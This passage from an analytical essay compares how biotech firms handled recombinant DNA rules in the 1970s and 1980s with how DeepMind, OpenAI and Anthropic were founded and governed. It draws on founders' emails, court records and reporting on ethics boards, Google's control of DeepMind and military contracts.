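Cook-Deegan blames confusion and competition. The scientists were racing day by day, while the NIH committee met once a quarter and an understaffed NIH office often relayed its decisions by telephone. In a later patent suit between the University of California and Lilly, the trial judge accepted that the breach might have begun by mistake, but found that the researchers had knowingly continued it. He also found that they had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiments and published data from it as if they had used the certified plasmid. He did not believe Rutter and Goodman's testimony that they had destroyed all of the DNA.

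He also found that commercial interests, closely tied to Genentech, had driven the continued use of the results. Goodman had contacted Lilly on 9 March and met people from Genentech on 12 March. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read, "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

The judge held the university's patent unenforceable, but in 1997 the appeals court reversed that part of the decision (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*). No one disputed the breach. The findings about what followed deserve more caution, because Lilly had an interest in making the university look bad, and its expert witness on where the data came from was Walter Gilbert, whose team had lost the race.

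The dates are better evidence than anyone's account of motives. Ullrich started in January, almost two months before the company contacts that the judge described, so the initial haste looks like scientific rivalry. Companies became involved in March, when the question was what to do with a result that the group should not have had. Academic competition was therefore enough to produce a breach, even in a laboratory bound by the Guidelines. Money later became a reason to keep quiet about it. If Goodman's notes are accurate, someone at Genentech knew about the breach six months before the public did, although the company had no duty to report it.

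The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. NIH was tougher on Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without authorisation. He resigned as head of his department, and NIH ended several of his grants early. Cook-Deegan counts these two cases as the only known violations of the Guidelines in federally funded research. Companies were not necessarily more careful. The Guidelines did not bind private firms, so a firm could not violate them, and it did not have to tell NIH if it had an accident.

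### Cambridge writes its own law

Local governments could bind companies even though NIH could not. In 1976 the Cambridge city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with a few added restrictions. The council adopted their report the following month. Several other towns, New York State and Maryland also made the Guidelines mandatory.

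Biogen had to deal with the Cambridge ordinance when it wanted a laboratory in the city. Public hearings began in October 1980, and the council asked a committee of citizens and experts to propose changes to the law. Rosenberg reported that the changes would require Biogen to follow the NIH Guidelines, set up internal controls, including on its fermentation, and accept auditing and monitoring. The company planned P1 and P2 laboratories, the two lowest levels of containment, and a 1,000-litre fermenter, a hundred times the size at which NIH review began. It must have expected the city's approval, because it started renovating the building before receiving it.

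Biogen opened in 1982 as the first company with a licence for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, according to MIT's *How to build a biotech renaissance*. Alfred Vellucci, who as mayor had led the campaign against the research, cut the ribbon and told the audience he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid its taxes".

MIT also says that the city's clear rules attracted venture capitalists, including Biogen's backer Ray Schaefer. That is hard to reconcile with the founders' decision to put their first headquarters in Geneva. But the rules seem to have given Biogen a way to get permission. In neighbouring Somerville, which was still planning hearings on an ordinance, Genetics Institute failed to get a building permit and withdrew its application in January 1981.

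### Did the firms comply because it was easy?

By the time companies had a formal way to comply with the rules, complying had become much easier. NIH's December 1978 revision lowered containment requirements for most experiments and exempted others. NIH then amended the rules about every three months, mostly to relax them. A company that volunteered to comply in 1980 accepted much looser restrictions than UCSF had faced in 1977. On this reading, its cooperation is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

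But a firm that was free to ignore the rules still needed a reason to follow even the easy ones, and the need for acceptance gave it one. A town could stop a firm from building, as Genetics Institute found out. Drug makers already needed the FDA's approval, and Califano had asked regulators, including the FDA, to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private research. A firm that ignored NIH's rules might therefore have met them again when it tried to sell its product. Johnson describes the steps taken to win acceptance for producing insulin on a large scale, which would have been unnecessary if falling standards had been enough to secure it.

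Firms therefore came forward because they needed trust and approval, and doing so was little burden because the rules were loosening. The fourth test is how they would have reacted to a refusal, which we can't infer from either fact. Talbot lists large-scale projects that NIH approved and none that it turned down. Genetics Institute did lose its site, but without a building permit it had to comply. Biogen comes closest to passing, because it sat through months of hearings and accepted controls beyond NIH's when it could have built somewhere else. Even so, Cambridge asked it only for time, money and paperwork, and never to give up a product.

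## Why were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic founded?

Several founders of the AI labs gave caution as a reason for founding them, which Boyer never did for Genentech. But much of what these founders have said about their motives dates from years later, when they were competing for staff and money or facing each other in court. What they wrote at the time is better evidence, and there is a great deal of it for OpenAI.

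### Shane Legg and the start of DeepMind

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the prediction seriously enough to start a doctorate on machine intelligence in 2003. According to TIME's 2023 profile of him, he met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers in London. The next year, they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Their mission was to solve intelligence by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any mental task a human can, and to use AGI to solve humanity's problems.

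That ambition is scientific and includes nothing about danger, but Legg was already talking about danger before DeepMind existed. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to about 50 people on 31 October 2009, which ended with a slide on a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

Legg also wrote a blog post that year about the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, a nonprofit that studied the risks of AI. The forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his impression that the institute trusted only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. Legg thought betting on one such design meant "almost certain failure". He preferred a parent organisation like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Safety research would continue in the background until one team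 got close, and then the priority would be to make that team's design as safe as possible.

This is the closest thing to a safety rationale for DeepMind from before its founding. In it, progress comes first and most of the safety work comes later.

In a 2011 interview, a year after DeepMind's founding, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Reporters rediscovered the interview when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014) quotes his remark that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. It leaves out his next point, that extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. He put the chance of the first at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

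He also argued for building AI before solving safety. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought abstract analysis of its dangers would be very unreliable.

Some of DeepMind's early investors shared his concern. They included Peter Thiel, who had also funded the Singularity Institute, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than for the return. They helped to fund a lab that OpenAI's founders would soon describe as a threat. DeepMind's founders were still concerned when Google bought the company, as Google's agreement to create an ethics board shows.

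Still, most of this evidence concerns Legg. His warnings don't establish what Hassabis or Suleyman wanted, and the mission all three founders shared was to build AGI.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015

Musk later sued OpenAI, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case had already made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them.

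The first is from 25 May 2015. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded "almost definitely not", so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would receive "startup-like compensation". He also said it would support all regulation.

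A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he thought would lead to the safest future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed with everything. In November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI's public account was milder. In its announcement of 11 December, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from any need to make money. It argued that human-level AI could do enormous good or damage, so the world needed a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Musk had said far more alarming things elsewhere, and alongside the announcement Nonprofit Quarterly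 (2015) quoted his description of AI as perhaps the "biggest existential threat to mankind".

The announcement also did not mention Google or DeepMind, which dominated the founders' private discussions. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits "to try to kill it". In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, he wrote that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

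Musk gave a more personal version at the trial. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports his testimony that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. In The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he says OpenAI exists because of that remark. Musk was testifying as a plaintiff about events more than ten years earlier, but the emails from that time independently document his fear of Google.

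### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

Musk also testified that he wanted an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google. The founding charter partly supports this, since it committed OpenAI to seek to create "open source technology for the public benefit", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*.

But the founders never promised unlimited openness, and their original announcement made an exception for safety. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it came out, and in that copy the founders want AI to be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The text now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible".

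The founders discussed that exception within weeks. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

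### Money and control

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments. In November 2015, Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had been working with a figure of $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

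OpenAI's founding researchers cared about more than money. They joined for $175,000 a year, although one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI laboratory. But competition for staff set in quickly. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

Brockman's private notes show that he was also thinking about his own wealth. In September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Roytburg, *Musk vs. Altman*, 2026). In his deposition, he said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "definitely mattered" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, 2026). The same blog quotes a note in which he calls it "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and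 convert it without him. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

He wrote the notes for himself, so they are good evidence of what he wanted in 2017. They are weaker evidence of why he helped found a nonprofit two years earlier, when there was no obvious route to a billion dollars.

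The 2017 negotiation was also about control. OpenAI (2024) published emails from it in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his share of the votes to fall as the board grew. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman objected that this arrangement could give him permanent control of AGI. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that they should not build a company in which Musk could create one.

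In the same letter, they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk, so its selection may be biased. But this letter embarrasses Altman and Brockman as well as Musk, and the court had already released it.

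Musk's testimony that he could have started a for-profit and deliberately did not is too simple, because in November 2015 he told Altman that it would probably be better to have a standard company with a parallel nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk really wanted control and left when he could not get it. The emails are consistent with that, but they also contain plenty of fear about AI from before anyone was negotiating over shares. The two motives are compatible, since someone who thinks the wrong person might control AGI can easily conclude that he should control it himself.

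### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic began in early 2021. Its founders were Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research; his sister Daniela, its former vice president of safety and policy; and at least nine colleagues, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

Anthropic (2021) stated its purpose on 28 May, when it announced that it had raised $124 million. It called itself an "AI safety and research company" and said it would use the money to develop large AI systems that were steerable, robust and interpretable (researchers could work out why they behaved as they did). Dario Amodei said the goal was to make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems in a way that benefits people. The company expected to focus on research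 for the time being.

The word "capable" matters because Anthropic planned from the start to build its own models, not only to study other people's. Its announcement listed earlier research by the team that the founders were proud of, including both safety work such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and GPT-3, the large language model that had made OpenAI's reputation.

The announcement gave no reasons for leaving OpenAI, but Amodei has explained the decision in later interviews. He has said that he and his colleagues believed unusually strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not make them safe. He has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling products. He said it was more productive to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to keep arguing about somebody else's.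 Amodei now competes with OpenAI, so his account may not be impartial. It also implies that the departure was partly about control, as the quarrel with Musk had been, since the founders wanted to make the decisions themselves.

Tallinn, who had already backed DeepMind, led the first investment round. Other investors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had wanted on OpenAI's governing board in 2015. Concern about AI thus helped Anthropic raise money, as it had helped OpenAI.

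In 2021, Anthropic put research first and deployment afterwards. It described its founding a little differently when it announced its third funding round, saying that it "was founded to build AI products that people can rely on" and to produce research on AI's opportunities and risks.

### The argument for taking part

All three labs have relied on some version of the same argument, which is that since advanced AI will be built anyway, cautious people should be among those who build it. It has four premises:

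1. People will build advanced AI whether or not a particular group of cautious people joins in.
2. The result will be safer if cautious people are among the builders.
3. They have to work at the frontier to have this influence.
4. Their entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Would someone else have built it anyway?

In an email of May 2015, Altman asserted that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, but he gave no argument for this. The biologists' moratorium is only a partial counterexample, because NIH paid for much of their work, whereas by 2015 Google and Facebook were funding AI research themselves. Altman was probably right that a few people could not have stopped AI development by staying out of it.

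One objection is that the belief that others will go ahead helps to make itself true, because if every capable group holds it, they all go ahead. The founders also did little to test whether rules could slow everybody down. In June 2015, Altman was planning a public letter on regulation, but suggested releasing it only after the lab had got going. He might have replied that people would listen more to the head of a serious lab.

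Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, raised a different objection in 2023, when he told TIME that the risks justify halting the development of ever more powerful AI. "Someone else will build it" is a good answer to a request that one lab abstain, but it does not answer Colson, because a general halt would stop the others too. One or more governments would have to enforce the halt, and the founders' best reply is that nobody had shown this was possible.

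### Do cautious builders make it safer?

Legg defended this by arguing that people cannot make something safe before they know how it works. He thought those who build it would learn this first, and would be more likely to use the knowledge well if they were worried about safety. His critics answer that researchers could study possible designs in theory and check that they are safe before building any. Legg told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the problems early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI to understand human values, and he put the chance of solving the rest by 2028 at 70 percent. The progress he described supports his approach, but his forecast is optimistic, and it was his job to make it come true.

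It is also hard to say who the cautious builders are, because each group trusted its own intentions and doubted someone else's. Legg had warned about AI for years, yet OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as the danger. By 2017, two of those founders had similar fears about Musk, and by 2021 a group of OpenAI employees had decided to build AI elsewhere.

OpenAI's founders answered this by relying on rules as well as character. Altman's proposed bylaws would have given the board a veto over dangerous releases, and Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they were willing to make themselves "easily firable". This makes the premise more plausible, provided the rules stay in force when they become expensive to follow.

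### Do they have to be at the frontier?

In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that a small laboratory could no longer keep up. He explained that Google's extra computers had once only let it run more experiments, which was not a great advantage, but researchers could now combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and the experiment's size mattered. A month later, he wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year. He added that it needed to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

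Anthropic's reason was narrower. It said researchers need large models to study because some safety problems may appear only in them. When it raised another $580 million, it said the money would pay for infrastructure to "explore and improve the safety properties" of such models. It reported some progress in working out how small language models produce their behaviour, but had only begun to understand large ones.

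One objection is that a lab that must have the best results every year has to behave much like a lab that simply wants to win, because it needs the same chips, researchers and eventually investors. Another is that the biologists who wrote the 1974 letter didn't need a company to influence their field. However, they could turn to NIH, while a worried AI researcher in 2015 had no comparable body to advise.

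Brockman thought a leading lab could fill part of that gap by setting an example. In January 2018, he wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that it should give governments unbiased advice and keep other developers honest. The case for being at the frontier is strongest for research that requires large models, and weaker for advice and example, which depend on whether anyone follows them.

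### Does another lab speed up the race?

Even if the other premises hold, a new lab with good intentions can increase the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the risk is 20 percent if a careless company builds AGI first and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has a one-in-four chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 20 percent to 17.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes every company hurry and adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 20.5 percent, slightly more than if the careful company had stayed out.

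Some people saw the problem early. In the forum discussion *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a commenter discussed a $15 million investment in the AI start-up Vicarious by Thiel's Founders Fund and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. He estimated that if it led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, the result would be about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research without strong incentives for safety. Legg said in 2011 that companies or governments might start an arms race if they secretly panicked.

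The labs' history fits the charge that each new safety-minded lab added a competitor. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to counter Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023. The judge in his lawsuit called it "ironic" that he was doing so despite the risks his lawyers had described. One reader of the founders' emails commented that DeepMind had no real competition before OpenAI dramatically intensified the race.

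OpenAI's founders would answer that competition was part of their aim. In March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* saying that if many AI agents had similar capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it is safer to have one leading lab or several competing ones. A single leading lab can slow down without being overtaken, but everyone then has to trust whoever runs it. Several competing labs reduce the need for that trust, but any lab that slows down risks being overtaken. Someone who trusted Hassabis and Google should have wanted OpenAI to stay out, but Musk did not trust them.

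Brockman also insisted that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email, he proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. The two were compatible only if OpenAI could grow that quickly without pushing others to do the same.

Anthropic has a better reply for its first years. Its founders were already working on frontier models, so at first they divided an existing team rather than creating a new one. They concentrated on research, and by the company's account they held back an early version of Claude in 2022 rather than release it ahead of competitors. That restraint is evidence of sincerity, but the reply weakens as the company hires more people and sells more products.

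In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, unintentionally accelerated the AI race he had hoped to slow down. He had founded a competitor, xAI, so he had a motive to blame both companies, but he was also admitting that his own plan had backfired.

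## What happened to DeepMind's safeguards inside Google?

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, four years after starting it. Because they would no longer own the technology, they asked for a safeguard, and Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Over the next seven years, they also tried to move their most powerful work out of Google's sole control. Their experience is an early test of whether rules can keep an AI lab cautious after it is sold.

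### An ethics board with no known members

Google did not confirm the ethics board when it announced its purchase of DeepMind. News of the board leaked to Efrati (2014), who reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price at about $500 million and described the board as a reported condition of the deal.

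DeepMind accepted Google's offer partly because Google had promised a neutral board to oversee DeepMind's future work, and it seems to have given up money to do so. Jaan Tallinn, one of DeepMind's early investors, said that as far as he knew, the offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He was not privy to the details of the negotiations, but as an investor he had a reason to notice a higher bid.

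The terms of the sale may also have restricted military use. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, describes the sale as conditional on Google not doing the kind of work it has since agreed to do for the Pentagon, including on autonomous weapons. The exact terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the condition was or who could enforce it.

Three years after the sale, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed. The newspaper had asked repeatedly and received one on-the-record answer, in January 2016. Demis Hassabis said then that the company had convened the board and that it was internal and confidential. He added that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened.

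The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that the board was meant to deal with long-term issues, so it was more important to do it well than to do it quickly. That is a reasonable argument for starting slowly, but it does not explain why the members' names had to be secret. DeepMind was more open about a separate panel it set up in 2016 to review its health projects, including its work with British hospitals. It named the members, who included the editor of *The Lancet*, and planned for them to publish an annual statement. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge of applied work, said they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly.

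In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research unit on the social effects of AI, which could inform the company's decisions but had no power to stop them. Legassick and Harding (2017) justified the unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* by saying that technologists must take responsibility for the impact of their work. Silicon Republic pointed out in *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) that the unit was not the promised board, whose membership was still unknown.

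*The Economist* reported in 2019 that the board had much more power than previously known. According to a 2021 article in The Verge recalling that report, the board supposedly owned any AGI that DeepMind created. If so, Google had agreed to give up what might become the most valuable part of its purchase. But there is no public record of the board making a decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have used that power.

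### Project Mario

The founders were not satisfied with the board either. In 2015, a year after the sale, they began talks with Google about a more independent structure. The effort was called Project Mario inside the company, and Sebastian Mallaby describes it in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his book about Hassabis. One proposal was a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents.

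Under simple majority voting, this would have changed who was in charge, because neither Alphabet nor DeepMind could have won a vote with only its own three members. Each would have needed at least two of the independents, who would therefore have decided any dispute in which the two companies voted as blocs. Much would have depended on who chose the independents and whether anyone could remove them.

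Mallaby's access to Hassabis makes his book both valuable and partial. The two talked for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. But the *Wall Street Journal* had described DeepMind's talks with Google five years earlier, citing people familiar with them. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the *Journal*'s report that DeepMind's founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofits use. They thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. OpenAI's founders used nearly the same reasoning when they set out to compete with DeepMind.

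Google called off the talks in 2021, and Hassabis told his staff on a video call that April. Google objected that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. An owner that pays for the research and answers to shareholders has an interest in controlling the results. The founders also had an interest in the outcome, since their proposal would have given DeepMind a third of the seats.

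The founders' weak bargaining position probably mattered as well, because they had sold DeepMind first and tried to settle the details of control afterwards. In 2014 they had other potential buyers, including Facebook, and could have refused to sell. By 2015 Google owned the company and paid its bills. The founders could still threaten to leave, but they would have had to give up the company's technology and find another source of computing power.

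Two events in 2019 cannot have helped the talks, although there is no direct evidence that either affected them. In April, Google cancelled an outside council meant to advise on its own AI work, barely more than a week after creating it, amid controversy over several members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). In August, DeepMind put Suleyman on leave after controversy over some of his projects (Turner and Bergen, 2019, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*). He had been DeepMind's main public advocate of ethical limits on AI.

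Hassabis told employees that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Such a council may catch careless projects, but it cannot protect the public from a harmful decision that those executives support.

Google's ownership of DeepMind explains this outcome better than competition from OpenAI's ChatGPT does. Google had no pressing reason to give up control of DeepMind, and it ended the talks about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

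### The merger with Google Brain

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made Google fear for its search business, and the company declared a "code red". In April 2023, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research team, to form Google DeepMind.

Google explained the merger in *Google DeepMind*, written by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai wrote that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but he announced no outside body that could check whether it did. Hassabis's message to staff, reproduced in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, linked the merger to the chance that AI would bring about one of the greatest transformations in history.

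Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, so he gained people and influence, but DeepMind was no longer separate. The new unit was to develop Google's most capable AI systems and contribute research to Google's products. According to Smith, a reporter at the technology site Sifted, DeepMind had previously operated largely independently, with Google's money and the freedom to pursue research with no immediate commercial use. During those years it developed AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

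Google later moved the team behind the Gemini app, its main consumer chatbot, into Google DeepMind as well. Google's *The AI opportunity* said this would allow "fast deployment of our new models". Hassabis was now responsible for a mass-market product, so any delay out of caution would hold up his own unit's launches.

### The promise about weapons

Google adopted a separate, company-wide policy on military AI in 2018, after a backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. In its AI Principles, it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed that promise in February 2025.

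Fourteen months later, Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The law therefore became the main limit on the Pentagon's use, whereas Google's own policy had once been stricter. The contract contained some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words".

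More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, argued against the deal internally for months and resigned in June. A group of DeepMind staff in London tried to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead.

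OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, so Google's decision was normal for the industry, though not the only option. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and telling the military to stop using its products. Google might have been treated similarly if it had kept its 2018 promise.

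An independent board might have approved the deal too. Its members could have decided that a democratic government should have access to the best models, or that the contract's restrictions were good enough. But Google would have had to persuade people who did not work for it. Instead, the company could withdraw its promise without asking anyone outside, and staff who objected had to rely on letters and resignations.

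### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's memos on its website (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026), and The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'* reproduces Pichai's in full. Pichai said they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI.

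Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Pichai did not appoint another chief executive, so DeepMind no longer had one of its own. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, and Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) shows that he already reported directly to Pichai as Google's chief AI architect.

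The change came during a commercial crisis. Google had missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, one of Gemini's leaders had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had left for Anthropic. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, which fits Kavukcuoglu's promotion in 2025. Google denied that power was shifting and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership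 and autonomy in research.

The three engineers spoke anonymously and cannot represent a large organisation. Some of their complaints, such as long hours and falling behind on coding, had nothing to do with safety. But events since 2021 also support their main claim. The end of the independence talks, the merger and the loss of DeepMind's chief executive post each brought the lab closer to its owner.

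### How much of the mission survived?

DeepMind's stated purpose, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems, has survived fairly well. Google DeepMind now says it works to ensure that AI "benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote on the day he took over that the mission of building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit "does not change". He added that his main focus was Google's plans for Gemini and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Speed is compatible with a mission to build AGI, but the safeguards were supposed to ensure that achieving it would be safe.

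A mission's guardians must keep their power, and DeepMind's safeguards fail that test. The ethics board never showed that it had any power, and Google rejected the structure that would have given some to outsiders. Google instead offered a council made up mostly of its own executives.

The evidence that DeepMind and Google made sacrifices is stronger for the early years. DeepMind apparently turned down a higher offer in 2014, and Google spent years funding research that had no obvious product. Since then, the clearest sacrifices have come from individuals such as Turner, who gave up his job. Google chose military work over its weapons promise when the two conflicted.

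By these tests, DeepMind's mission has survived as a statement and as a research programme, but the arrangements for protecting it from Google have not. This looks like mission drift, because Google never announced that it was abandoning DeepMind's purpose and had an ordinary business reason for almost every step.

### Is influence worth more than a guarantee?

Hassabis replies that influence from inside Google is worth more than formal guarantees. A board can delay or veto a project, but it cannot design a safer model. Someone who runs the laboratory can choose its research, hire people who care about safety, and argue with Google's chief executive before a decision is final. If DeepMind had insisted on independence and left Google, it might have had sound governance but too little computing power to influence how AI developed.

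AlphaFold supports his argument, since DeepMind used Google's resources for science that another owner might have cut. His new job as Alphabet's chief scientist may support it too, if the position lets him shape decisions across the company. He now has more time for public policy, and in July he proposed an American standards body for frontier labs. In his farewell memo as chief executive, he said he wanted to "help influence what is to come".

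A guarantee is meant to fix two weaknesses of personal influence. Outsiders cannot see influence, so they cannot tell whether Hassabis opposed a decision and lost, or agreed with it. Influence also depends on the involvement of the person who has it. Some DeepMind employees already thought Hassabis was absent from the daily work on Gemini, although Google disputed this. Under the new arrangement, he advises on the models while Kavukcuoglu runs the unit.

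The dispute over the Pentagon deal shows how hard it can be to rely on well-placed people. Turner tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, but Google kept the deal. In August, Dean left too. He was starting a public benefit corporation, with Google as an investor, and told *The New York Times* that the new company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest.

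## Did OpenAI's nonprofit mission survive its need for capital?

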